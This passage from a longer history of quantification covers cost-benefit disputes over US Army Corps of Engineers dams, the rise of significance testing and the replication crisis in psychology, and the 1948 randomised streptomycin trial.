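Some of the railways' doubts were justified. The Corps estimated a waterway's benefit by multiplying the tons it would carry by the saving per ton compared with rail. According to Resources' *Waterway Criteria*, the Corps calculated this saving from the prices that railways and barge lines charged, not from what carrying the goods cost them. Rail and barge prices exceeded costs by different margins, so part of the measured saving was only a difference in profit. The Corps's forecasts could also overlook how a railway would respond to the competition. In 1960 the Corps began an overhaul to remove such biases.

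Other government agencies put more pressure on the Corps than business did. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry western states, and in the late 1930s both it and the Corps wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the project was to go to the Bureau if irrigation would bring the greater benefit, and to the Corps if flood control would. The agencies measured the benefits by different methods and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau. Farmers also took sides. Federal law limited how much land one owner could irrigate with the Bureau's water, so large landowners had reason to prefer the Corps. The dispute lasted more than a decade.

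The agencies tried to end such feuds by negotiating a common method. When that failed, they looked to economic theory for an authority that none of them controlled. They increasingly hired academic economists, while the Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pressed for uniform rules. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (2007), Porter stresses that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists became involved. He regards its very impersonal style as an adaptation to the constrained political situations that created the demand for it.

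### The choice of a discount rate

All these people were fighting over the benefit-cost ratio, the total value of a project's benefits divided by the total value of its costs. A project passes if the ratio is above one. Most of a dam's costs come at the start and its benefits arrive over decades, so analysts first convert future sums to present values using a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse. At a rate *r*, the present value of a benefit that arrives in *t* years is its amount divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Five million dollars in 30 years is worth about $2.1 million now at 3%, but only about $0.9 million at 6%.

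Suppose a dam costs $100 million at once and yields $5 million at the end of each year for 50 years. With equal yearly benefits *B*, an initial cost *C* and a life of *n* years, the formula becomes:

ratio = (*B* / *C*) × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*] / *r*

At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are worth about $129 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is 1.29 and the dam passes the test. At 6%, they are worth about $79 million, so the ratio is 0.79 and the dam fails the test. Only the discount rate differs between the two calculations. Benefits equal costs at a rate of just over 4.4%.

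The American agencies used rates above and below that threshold. To convert uneven benefits into a yearly average, the Department of Agriculture generally used 2% and the Bureau of Reclamation 2.5%. The Corps used the local rate on long-term private loans, generally 4 to 5%. These rates give the following results for the imaginary dam.

| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
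| 2% (Agriculture) | $157 million | 1.57 |
| 2.5% (Reclamation) | $142 million | 1.42 |
| 4% (Corps, low end) | $107 million | 1.07 |
| 5% (Corps, high end) | $91 million | 0.91 |

Three honest officials could therefore apply the same formula to the same facts and disagree about whether to build. The agencies also disagreed about which prices to use. The Corps and the Department of Agriculture valued benefits at current prices, while the Bureau used its own estimate of average prices over a longer period.

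Fixing a single discount rate by law would make the agencies consistent, but it would not show that the rate was right. One argument is that the government should use its borrowing rate, and another is that it should use the return the money would have earned in private hands, which is usually higher. Both arguments involve a judgment about how much people alive now should give up for people fifty years from now, which a river survey cannot settle. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* still describes the assumptions underlying the Corps's analyses as central to which projects go ahead.

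The rules have multiplied since then, without ending the arguments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists executive orders, budget circulars and a 1983 set of principles that govern evaluations by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, and in 2019 it was still asking the Corps to be more transparent about them. A history of flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that official cost-benefit analysis failed to relieve a long political deadlock there and even added to it. In an oral history for the Corps, an engineer who had worked for both the Corps and the Bureau doubted whether refining the analysis had improved the answers, though he said it "makes it appear like we are getting better answers".

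A cost-benefit ratio that an agency can manipulate slightly may still be enough to stop the worst dams. *The Political Economy of Pork*, a statistical study of proposed Army Corps of Engineers projects, compared the recommendations of three institutions with what one would expect if nobody in Congress had interfered. Legislators did steer money to their own projects, which significantly reduced efficiency, but economic efficiency and fairness were also prominent considerations in the decisions.

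### Fields where everybody knows everybody

Porter finds the same contrast within science. He compares weak disciplines to societies of strangers, where everybody is in a way an outsider and informal ways of settling disagreements don't work well, so people rely on formal rules of method. Researchers in a small, tightly knit field, such as high-energy physics (the study of subatomic particles with large accelerators), can rely on what they know about each other. As Ravetz summarises the chapter, these physicists form a community of trust. They judge a new claim largely by their detailed, unwritten knowledge of who made it and how good that person's work usually is, and they treat refereed publication as secondary. This trust does not extend to the lower-status staff who do the routine technical work, and they have to follow strict procedures.

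This resembles Boyle's circle, where gentlemen believed one another and disregarded their assistants. It also explains why Porter finds more strict numerical rules in economics, sociology and psychology than in physics. If people adopted such rules because their subject was advanced, physicists should have the most.

Particle physicists, however, do have at least one very strict rule. By convention, they don't announce a discovery until the signal is so strong that chance alone would produce one like it less than once in about three million tries. They may have adopted this rule because they look for new particles in many places and had too many false alarms, in which case it didn't come from hostile outsiders. Porter could reply that experiments now involve thousands of people, most of whom have never met, so the field has itself become something of a society of strangers, but the first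 explanation is simpler.

### Does distrust cause the numbers?

Porter's three cases differ in many ways besides trust. France had a centralised state, while the United States had agencies with overlapping duties and a legislature that chose projects one by one. British actuaries were protecting private companies, while the French and American officials were spending public money. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, so the comparison by itself shows only that distrust and strict rules tend to occur together.

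Porter's argument also risks being circular. He suggests defining an elite as the people who may use discretion in matters of public interest, and he takes the accountants' deference to routine as a sign that they were not one. That definition makes it trivially true that elites use discretion, so testing the thesis requires other evidence of a profession's standing, such as its schools or its pay. The French engineers clearly qualify as an elite on such evidence. The Army engineers fit the thesis less easily, because they were also an elite by most ordinary measures. In the nineteenth century, the Corps took the top graduates of West Point, the army's academy. But they lacked protection from rivals who could question them in public. "Exposed" therefore describes them better than "weak", and Porter's own account of the Corps mainly emphasizes its exposure.

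The order of events in the American case is better evidence than the comparison between countries. By 1936 the Corps had the staff, the legal test and the habit of calculating. It spelled out its methods in detail mainly after the electricity companies, the railways and the other agencies had challenged them, and on the points they had challenged. This is strong evidence that conflict caused the standardisation, but poor evidence that it caused the calculation, which the Corps was already doing when most people still took its word.

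The obvious rival explanation is administrative convenience. An organisation with hundreds of possible dams and a limited budget needs some way to compare them, even if everybody trusts it. Porter lists convenience among the reasons accountants gave up their judgment. But each agency could have had this convenience with its own method, as it did until the agencies came into conflict over the Kings River. The programme also grew at the same time as the opposition to it, and Porter says the extra money attracted the opponents. Growth may have had an effect of its own that we can't isolate from the history.

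Another explanation is that officials were copying the success of the natural sciences. Florin and Porter discussed this in conversations that began in 2017 and appeared in the magazine *Triple Canopy*. Porter argued that accountants and engineers developed their methods to solve their own problems, and that they often held themselves to a more inflexible standard than natural scientists do. An experimenter is usually free to change his method halfway through. Porter conceded that these professions valued the dignity of science, which they understood as uniform and rigorous calculation. Imitation therefore probably helped the rules gain acceptance, even if it didn't produce them.

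State-building is harder to separate from distrust. A central government wants figures in a standard form because its officials can't visit every district, and it may want them even where it trusts the people there. In Porter's example from French mental hospitals, the inspector-general of asylums published standard tables in 1867 so that he could combine the statistics of every institution. Some doctors objected that their own asylum was distinctive and that its categories would not fit, and the scheme ended with the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Nobody seems to have accused the doctors of cheating. An official may ask for the same table because he has never met a doctor or because he suspects him of lying, and Porter's formula covers both cases, since it mentions "distance" as well as "distrust". That breadth makes his thesis harder to refute.

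Other scholars doubt that officials always turn to numbers to defend themselves. Horvath (2018), in *Ideals of Order*, argues that cost-benefit analysis and planned budgeting spread after the Second World War as neighbouring fields borrowed and repurposed one another's practices. This could explain why organisations that nobody was attacking adopted them too. Bidet (2020), in *Economizing as Exploring Valuations*, studied French telephone engineers between 1880 and 1938, who first tried to reduce losses of force in the work and gradually came to ask how useful a call was to the people making it. In her account, they calculated mainly to find out something they did not know. Dupuit's question about the bridge was of the same kind, and he belonged to one of the most secure professions in Europe.

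These objections leave Porter with a narrower claim than readers often take from his book. Experts calculate for many reasons, including curiosity. They tend to give up the right to depart from the calculation when somebody who distrusts them can make them justify each departure, as the railways did at the Corps's hearings and as drug regulators would later do to manufacturers. Many people distrusted the actuaries, but until 1870 nobody made them publish their assumptions, and even then nobody told them which to use.

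## Significance testing: how a method of inference became a ritual

American psychologists of the 1930s also had outsiders to convince. School administrators paid for much of their applied research and wanted to know whether a new teaching method raised pupils' scores on average, so psychologists began comparing the averages of two groups. They had to decide whether a difference was real or due to chance. At first they used their judgment, considering how big the difference was, how much the scores varied and what earlier studies had found.

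By the mid-1950s, psychologists mostly relied on a significance test, rather than their own judgment, to decide whether to accept a result. The test calculates how easily chance alone could have produced the result. In *Statistical Rituals* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that few articles used such tests before 1940, but by 1955–56 more than 80% of articles in four leading journals did. He argues that psychologists had turned a method of inference into a ritual, and that this later helped fill journals with findings that other researchers could not repeat.

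### Fisher, Neyman and Pearson

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else in the statistical model, is true. Suppose someone throws a die twice and gets two sixes. A fair die does this once in 36 tries, so p is about .03. This is not the probability that the die is fair. Working that out also requires knowing how common loaded dice are and how often they show a six. A die from a new board game is probably fair even after two sixes, while a die from a known cheat may well be loaded, but the p-value is the same for both.

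The British statistician Ronald Fisher brought these tests into experimental research, beginning with agriculture and genetics in the 1920s. In 1935 he called 5% a usual and convenient standard, and wrote that experimenters were prepared to ignore results that did not meet it. He later changed his mind, and Gigerenzer's *Mindless statistics* (2004) quotes him saying in 1956 that no scientist has a fixed level "at which from year to year, and in all circumstances, he rejects hypotheses". Fisher now wanted researchers to report the exact p-value and to use the test only on problems they knew little about. They also had to choose the null hypothesis themselves. It could be, for example, that smoking falls by five cigarettes a day rather than not at all. Fisher also did not think one significant result was enough. In *Gigerenzer at the PSA*, a post on her blog Error Statistics, the philosopher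 Deborah Mayo quotes his view that a phenomenon is demonstrable only when we can design an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, a British statistician, thought researchers should not test a hypothesis without stating an alternative. In their method, the researcher states two hypotheses and decides, before collecting data, how often she is willing to make each of two errors. She makes a Type I error, with probability α, if she rejects the first hypothesis when it is true, and a Type II error, with probability β, if she rejects the second when it is true. The power of the test is 1 − β, the chance of detecting an effect that exists.

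Gigerenzer gives the example of a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. Plates with an average diameter of 8 mm are fine, but plates averaging 10 mm could harm patients. She would rather stop production unnecessarily than ship bad plates, so she might accept a false alarm on one good day in ten to miss only one bad day in a thousand. If the diameters of single plates have a standard deviation of 2 mm, she can calculate that she must measure 20 plates a day and stop production when their average exceeds about 8.6 mm. When she stops, she acts as if something were wrong, though she may think that nothing is.

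Fisher thought this made sense in a factory, where someone repeats the same test every day, but not in science. He called Neyman's position "childish", and Neyman called some of Fisher's tests "worse than useless". But they agreed that nobody should apply either method mechanically, so both methods were what Daston calls thick rules. Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that their tests needed "discretion and understanding", and Pearson later explained that they had deliberately left a gap in the mathematics for personal judgment about the hypotheses, the error rates and the size of effect that mattered.

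### The null ritual

The procedure that psychologists adopted was much thinner. Gigerenzer calls it the null ritual, and it has three steps:

1. Set up a null hypothesis of "no difference" or "zero correlation", without specifying what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. Reject the null hypothesis if p is below 5%, and then accept your own.
3. Always do this.

The researcher no longer has to choose a null hypothesis, balance two kinds of error, or ask whether a test is needed at all. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, describe a student whose two groups had exactly the same average. He thought it unscientific just to say so, so he ran a test to show that the averages did not differ significantly.

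Psychologists learned the ritual from textbooks, mostly by non-statisticians. J. P. Guilford's textbook, first published in 1942, was probably the most widely read. He considered statistical power "too difficult to discuss", and his 1965 edition cites about 100 authors but not Neyman or Pearson. Publishers also preferred a single method. Hays, another successful textbook author, told Gigerenzer that he dropped a chapter on a rival approach because his publisher wanted a cookbook with no hint of alternatives.

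Journal editors then enforced the recipe. Arthur Melton, who edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, made clear in 1962 that he wanted p-values below .01, not just below .05. In its 1974 publication manual, the American Psychological Association warned authors not to read anything into results that narrowly missed significance. It told them to treat the results section "like an income tax return" and take what was coming to them, but no more. Such rules appealed to editors because the numbers of psychologists, journals and articles had grown rapidly. An editor with many manuscripts by strangers could compare p-values without knowing the authors or their subjects, and could point to a rule when he rejected a paper.

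This fits Porter's claim that people rely on formal rules where they can't rely on knowing one another, as does the order in which psychologists took up the tests. Educational psychologists and parapsychologists, who study phenomena such as telepathy, were among the first. Researchers on perception, who belonged to the core of the discipline, resisted for years. German professors didn't have to prove their usefulness to schools, and they adopted the tests only after the Second World War. But part of this pattern may also be explained by how much each field needed the tests. A psychologist who studies perception can often see an effect in every person she tests, while someone looking for a small average difference between two classrooms needs a way to distinguish it from chance.

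Scholars disagree about where the ritual came from. Gigerenzer calls it an incoherent hybrid that takes its single hypothesis from Fisher and its yes-or-no decision from Neyman and Pearson. Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson*, a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, argues that psychologists adopted Fisher alone. Schimmack developed the argument in a long discussion with ChatGPT, so the post is not a strong authority, but readers can check its main points: the fixed 5% level is in Fisher's 1935 book, and psychologists hardly ever calculated β. Gigerenzer also says the ritual leaves out power, so the two mainly disagree about who inspired the yes-or-no decision. Mayo objects on Error Statistics that Gigerenzer exaggerates the differences between the two schools, and she denies that their methods are inconsistent. Schimmack seems right about Fisher's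 1935 book, but the older Fisher would have rejected the ritual too.

### What psychologists thought a p-value was

In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) tested whether psychologists at six German universities understood p-values. They described an experiment with p = .01 and asked which of six statements followed from it. None did, and they had told participants this was possible. All 44 students, who had passed a course on significance testing, accepted at least one statement, as did 90% of the 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics and 80% of the 30 people who did.

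| False reading of p = .01 | Students | Lecturers | Statistics teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is definitely false | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| We know the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32% | 26% | 17% |
| The research hypothesis is definitely true | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| We know the probability that the research hypothesis is true | 59% | 33% | 33% |
| We know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | 68% | 67% | 73% |
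| 99% of repeat experiments would give a significant result | 41% | 49% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The sample was small, and the headline figures depend a good deal on the fifth statement, which is easy to confuse with the correct definition of α. The sixth is a more obvious mistake. Two dice have about a 3% chance of landing on two sixes, but getting that result once doesn't mean that 97% of later throws will repeat it. Pooling several surveys, Gigerenzer found that 20% of 115 psychologists who taught statistics or methods made this mistake, as did 39% of 724 other academic psychologists.

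Someone who believes that p = .01 means a repeat of the experiment has a 99% chance of success has no reason to repeat it. Psychologists very rarely repeated experiments. A 1959 review of 362 articles found no replications, and a 2012 review found them in about 1% of articles. Journals also had little interest in printing replications, so the misreading of p-values may not be the main reason they were rare. Either way, psychologists had a consistent procedure but did almost nothing to validate it.

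### How honest tests produce false findings

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 50% power and a 5% threshold. They detect 50 of the 100 real effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5%, or 45, also reach significance by chance. That makes 95 significant results, and 45 of them are false. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the general formula is:

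false share = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π]

The table shows what happens when the power or the threshold changes. The last row uses the same sample size as the first, so its stricter threshold also lowers the power.

| Threshold | Power | True effects found | False alarms | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 5% | 37% | 37 | 45 | 55% |
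| 5% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 20 | 4.5 | 18% |

The first two rows use realistic values for power. In 1962 Jacob Cohen estimated that studies in a leading psychology journal had a median power of 46% to detect a medium-sized effect. In 1989 Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer examined that journal's successor and found that power had dropped to 37%. Only 2 of the 64 reports they examined mentioned power.

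When a test has low power, researchers can also mistake a non-significant result for evidence that the null hypothesis is true. In a 1978 study, two psychologists asked whether five- and six-year-olds judge the area of a rectangle by adding its height and width or by multiplying them. They treated adding as the null hypothesis, got a non-significant result and concluded that young children add. They never worked out what multiplying would predict. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared the data with both predictions and found that the children's ratings were closer to multiplying. If the children were multiplying, the tests had less than a one in ten chance of detecting it.

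With power this low, many studies of real effects should fail, yet more than 90% of articles in major psychology journals reported significant results. Researchers must have been leaving failures out or finding ways to avoid them. In a survey of 2,155 American psychologists, half had an incentive to answer honestly, and 67% of that half admitted they had failed to report everything they measured, while 58% admitted they had collected more data after checking whether their results were significant. A researcher who tests five unrelated measures and reports whichever one is significant has a 23% chance of a false alarm, since 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

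Selecting significant results also exaggerates real effects. At 50% power, a study reaches significance only if chance pushes the estimate above the true effect, and significant estimates are on average about 40% too high. Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2018), in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*, name this kind of selection as one reason findings often fail to replicate.

Nobody knows the share of true hypotheses in any field, so we can't use the arithmetic to work out how many published findings are false. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in 2005 that most are. *Czy naukowcy się mylą?*, an article on research errors from the Polish news site OKO.press, cites a 2014 estimate of about 14% for medicine. It also explains p = .05 as a 5% probability that the result is due to chance, one of the mistakes Haller and Krauss found.

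### The replication projects

Researchers had to repeat studies to find out how many findings held up. Scientists at the biotech company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark articles, mostly on cancer, and succeeded with 6. The drug company Bayer confirmed the original findings in 14 of 67 projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies and got a significant result in 36% of the cases where the original had one. People began to speak of a replication crisis.

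The largest recent project is SCORE, which covers the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Independent reviewers approved the plans in advance, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. For 151 claims (55.1%), the replications found a significant result in the original direction. According to Stewart-Williams, in *Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, the effects that held up were roughly half their original size. Psychology does not seem unusually bad, as *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

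The imaginary field with 1,000 hypotheses would have a replication rate of about 54% if its 95 significant results went through replications this powerful. The match with 55.1% proves little, because a field that tested more true hypotheses and used flexible analysis more often could have the same rate.

A single failed replication doesn't show that the original study was wrong. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combined the two, correcting for possible bias in the original, rejected the hypothesis of no effect for between 59.2% and 81.3% of the pairs, but the combined effect sizes were much closer to the replication's than to the original's. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* fairly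 objects that nobody has said what rate would be acceptable. A field that pursues risky ideas should expect more failures than one that tests safe ideas. Effects that shrink by half are harder to excuse, because readers use published effect sizes to decide whether a school programme is worth its cost.

### Do the repairs work?

The best-known reform is preregistration. A researcher files her hypotheses and planned analysis in a public record before she sees the data, so that she can't later choose whichever analysis gives a significant result. This requires the same self-restraint that the atlas makers practiced, but outsiders can check it. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result. In 2017, 72 researchers proposed a third reform, lowering the significance threshold from .05 to .005.

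The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the table shows that researchers would also miss most real effects unless they used much larger samples. Gigerenzer thinks the change would not reduce the confusion, since people who misread .05 would misread .005 too. He also points out that medical researchers often registered clinical trials after collecting the data, or reported different outcomes from those they had registered, and that reviewers rarely checked the reports against the registrations.

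The evidence for registered reports is better. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 of them in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison shows that journals can remove most of the pressure for positive results, but not that the positive results in registered reports are true.

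SCORE's results can't show whether the reforms worked, because most of its papers appeared before journals widely adopted them. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 newer articles, which a leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams tried to get the same numbers from the same data. They fully succeeded with 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but with only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The main difficulty was reconstructing the authors' earlier choices about how to clean the data, exclude cases and build variables. These checks concern transparency, and a fully reproducible article can still report a fluke.

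The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder is more pessimistic. The abstract of his 2025 UC Irvine talk, *Has The Replication Crisis Led to Better Methods?*, describes the reforms as well-intentioned new rituals that do little for good inference. That is too harsh on registered reports, but it is a fair warning about preregistration, which an editor can easily treat as another formality.

### The procedure, its misuse or the incentives

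The procedure itself is partly at fault. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, almost half the significant results are false even though nobody cheats or misreads a p-value. Very large samples create a different problem. Almost any two groups differ slightly in almost everything, so rejecting "no difference" is very weak support for a theory. Niels Waller took the answers of more than 81,000 people to a personality questionnaire and had a computer guess at random, for each of 511 items, whether men or women would score higher. The tests confirmed 46% of the guesses.

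But significance tests need not lead to this. Particle physicists also use a threshold, a far stricter one, but they usually have a theory that predicts what a new particle would look like, and they want a second experiment to find it too. In his later years, Fisher would have asked for the repeat experiment, and Neyman and Pearson would have asked for the specific prediction. Psychologists went wrong by dropping these requirements while still relying on the threshold.

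Gigerenzer accepts that careers depend on publishing significant results, but he denies that incentives explain everything. If researchers were only responding to incentives, he argues, they would understand p-values and run studies with enough statistical power to get significant results. This argument is weaker than it looks, because psychologists aren't rewarded for understanding p-values, and small studies can be a good strategy. If one large study has a 17% chance of finding a small effect, five studies a fifth of that size have about a 29% chance of producing at least one significant result, and the researcher can leave the other four unpublished. Gigerenzer concedes that this strategy is possible but doubts that many researchers think it through.

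Gigerenzer's better evidence comes from an editor who tried to remove the incentive. Geoffrey Loftus edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997 and asked authors for graphs with error bars in place of routine tests. According to Gigerenzer, the share of articles relying only on the null ritual fell from 53% to 32%, then rose to 55% by 2000 under Loftus's successor. Many authors were anxious about giving up their p-values. Loftus asked for about 300 confidence intervals, which show the range of values compatible with the data, and estimated that he had calculated about 100 of them himself. Habit and poor training clearly mattered, but these authors also had to publish in other journals whose editors still wanted p-values, so Loftus had removed the incentive only at his own journal.

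The most damaging step was probably to make significance a condition of publication. This gave honest researchers a reason to leave failures unpublished and less honest ones a reason to keep analysing, so readers saw only the successes. Registered reports address this directly. Gigerenzer would go further and have editors reject papers that call results "significant", and have universities teach students to choose among several statistical methods.

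His proposal would let researchers use their own judgment again, and readers would again have to decide whether to trust it. *No single recipe for research?*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, describes a test of how far competent analysts agree. In it, 457 analysts re-examined the data from 100 published studies, about five to a study. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of their analyses, but all the analysts of a study agreed with it for only 34% of the studies. The university attributes the differences to choices between equally valid methods, not to incompetence or bias. A reader who sees only one analysis, even an honest one, usually can't tell whether other analysts would have reached the same conclusion.

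## The randomised trial and the testimony of physicians

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a doctor who wanted to know whether a treatment worked usually had to take the word of physicians who had tried it. An eminent physician would give a drug to a series of patients, describe how they fared and recommend it to others. His colleagues had not seen the patients, so they judged the report largely by its author, as Boyle's readers had done.

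Physicians' reports on a treatment are least reliable when some patients recover without help, as many did even from advanced tuberculosis of the lungs. For about a decade from 1925, doctors often treated the disease with sanocrysin, a gold compound. Yoshioka (1998), in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*, describes how a team in Detroit tested it in 1931. They sorted 24 patients into two closely matched groups and flipped a coin to decide which group would get sanocrysin. The other group got injections of distilled water and did better. Doctors who had praised sanocrysin had seen real recoveries, but they had no way to tell how the same patients would have done without it.

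Many nineteenth-century doctors disliked the obvious remedy, which was to count cases. Matthews (2026), in the first part of a history of randomised trials, reports that some objected to replacing professional judgment with probabilities. Others thought the mathematics was a kind of charlatanism that made medicine look more exact than it was. Doctors also feared that statisticians would come between them and the individual patient.

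### Every second patient

Doctors who did compare treatments mostly used alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. Some were plainly responding to suspicious colleagues. In 1854 Thomas Graham Balfour described a test of whether belladonna prevents scarlet fever. He had divided 151 boys by taking them alternately from a list, "to avoid the imputation of selection" (quoted in Chalmers, 2011, *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*).

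Alternation leaves a doctor nothing to decide if he follows it, but he knows what the next patient will get and can act on that knowledge. In the early 1930s, Britain's Medical Research Council ran a trial of a pneumonia serum at several hospitals. As Matthews recounts, doctors put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, so this would have made the serum look better than it was. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the draft report in 1933, and his criticism was so damning that the Council's secretary would not show it even to the doctors who had run the trial.

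Hill still recommended alternation in his 1937 textbook and claimed that no bias could enter. He later explained that he had avoided random numbers because he thought they might scare doctors off. Matthews (2026), in the second part of his history, finds this hard to believe, since the same book taught doctors about standard errors and correlation.

### The streptomycin trial

Streptomycin, an antibiotic isolated in the United States in 1943, protected guinea pigs against tuberculosis. The disease was killing some 25,000 people a year in Britain, and the government could afford only 50 kg of the drug. The BBC broadcast emergency appeals for it, and a black market developed. The Medical Research Council began its trial in 1947 and published the results in 1948.

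The trial had 107 patients. John Crofton, who ran one hospital's part in it, describes the arrangements in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004). Patients had to be between 15 and 30, with acute, worsening disease in both lungs that doctors could not treat by collapsing a lung to rest it. A doctor with such a patient sent the details to a central office, where a panel decided whether to accept the patient. The doctor therefore could not decide for himself which of his patients made a fair test of the drug.

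Once the panel had accepted a patient, someone at the office opened the next numbered envelope for the patient's hospital and sex. The card inside assigned the patient to either streptomycin and bed rest or bed rest alone, which was the standard treatment. Hill had set the order of the cards using random numbers, so no doctor could choose who got the drug.

The sealed envelopes removed a less obvious kind of discretion by hiding the next assignment. A doctor who can predict it may change what he tells a patient, or wait for a healthier patient before filling a place on the drug. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* therefore treats drawing up a random order and hiding it as separate steps. In the streptomycin trial, neither the investigators nor the coordinator knew the order.

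Patients in the streptomycin trial had a chest X-ray every month. Three specialists graded the X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. They settled their disagreements, which were usually slight, by discussion. The trial still depended on their trained judgment, but hoping that the drug worked could no longer lead them to see improvement in the patients who had received it.

| Result | Streptomycin and bed rest (55 patients) | Bed rest alone (52 patients) |
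|---|---|---|
| Died within 6 months | 4 (7%) | 14 (27%) |
| Considerable improvement on X-ray | 51% | 8% |
| No bacilli found in sputum at 6 months | 8 (15%) | 2 (4%) |
| Died within 12 months | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |

Crofton reports 15 early deaths in the control group, but Armitage (2009), *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, gives a ratio of death rates of 3.70, which is consistent with 14. Armitage puts the p-value for the difference in deaths between .01 and .001. The X-ray figures come from Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*.

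The doctors at the bedside knew who was getting the drug, and the control patients received no dummy injections. Philip D'Arcy Hart, the trial committee's secretary, admitted in *A change in scientific approach* (1999) that the streptomycin trial was inferior in these respects to a trial of a cold remedy he had helped run a few years earlier. More hopeful nursing could have helped the streptomycin patients a little, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference in deaths.

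### Whom the envelopes protected

In 1955 Hill listed three advantages of random allocation. It kept the doctor's bias out, stopped him from overcorrecting for a bias he suspected in himself, and prevented anyone from accusing him of rigging the groups. The first two concern the doctor's struggle with himself, as in Daston and Galison's account of mechanical objectivity, while the third concerns his critics, as in Porter's account.

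The doctors had another reason to welcome the envelopes. Many more people wanted streptomycin than could have it, and an editorial published with the results noted that the new method "removed personal responsibility from the clinician". When a physician tried to get a patient into the trial, Hart's secretary replied that the organisers did not decide who would be treated. Yoshioka thinks this protection from outside pressure was as important as Hill's concern for comparable groups. Rank still had influence, though. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the Council found him streptomycin outside the trial. Crofton recalls that the prestige of the chairman, who had been one of Winston Churchill's doctors, helped to reassure doctors that the trial was ethical.

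Ronald Fisher, whose significance tests psychologists were then adopting, had given a further argument for randomising. Nobody can list everything that affects a patient's recovery, so nobody can make two groups equal in all of it. Random allocation distributes even the unknown causes by chance, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. Matthews argues that Hill never fully understood this and so undersold his own method. Fisher's argument also answers the criticism that randomised groups can still differ by bad luck. *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness* (Senn, 2020) makes this point in its title, in reply to two philosophers who question the special status of trials.

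### A legal condition

No law required the British trial, but in the United States controlled trials became a condition for selling a drug. The historian Harry Marks explains how in *The Progress of Experiment*, which treats drug regulation and the reform of medical treatment as a single story. The reformers he describes were mostly academic physicians who distrusted the drug companies' advertising and doubted that the ordinary doctor could see through it. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, whose experts examined the companies' claims. At that stage the reformers were trying to replace bad testimony with better testimony.

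The reformers later relied more on experiments. In his earlier thesis, *Ideas as reforms*, Marks argues that the controlled experiment was used both to settle scientific questions and to regulate medical practice. The reformers wanted to "constrain and direct the average practitioner's use of medical treatments". This complicates Porter's account, in which the Army engineers adopted strict rules to defend themselves against outsiders, because here the leaders of a profession were also trying to impose rules on their own colleagues.

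A 1938 law required American companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver was already investigating the industry's prices and marketing when doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. The thalidomide disaster concerned safety, but the outcry helped Congress pass the drug amendments of 1962, which required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs worked. The law defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specified that these investigations needed, among other things, a comparison group and precautions against bias.

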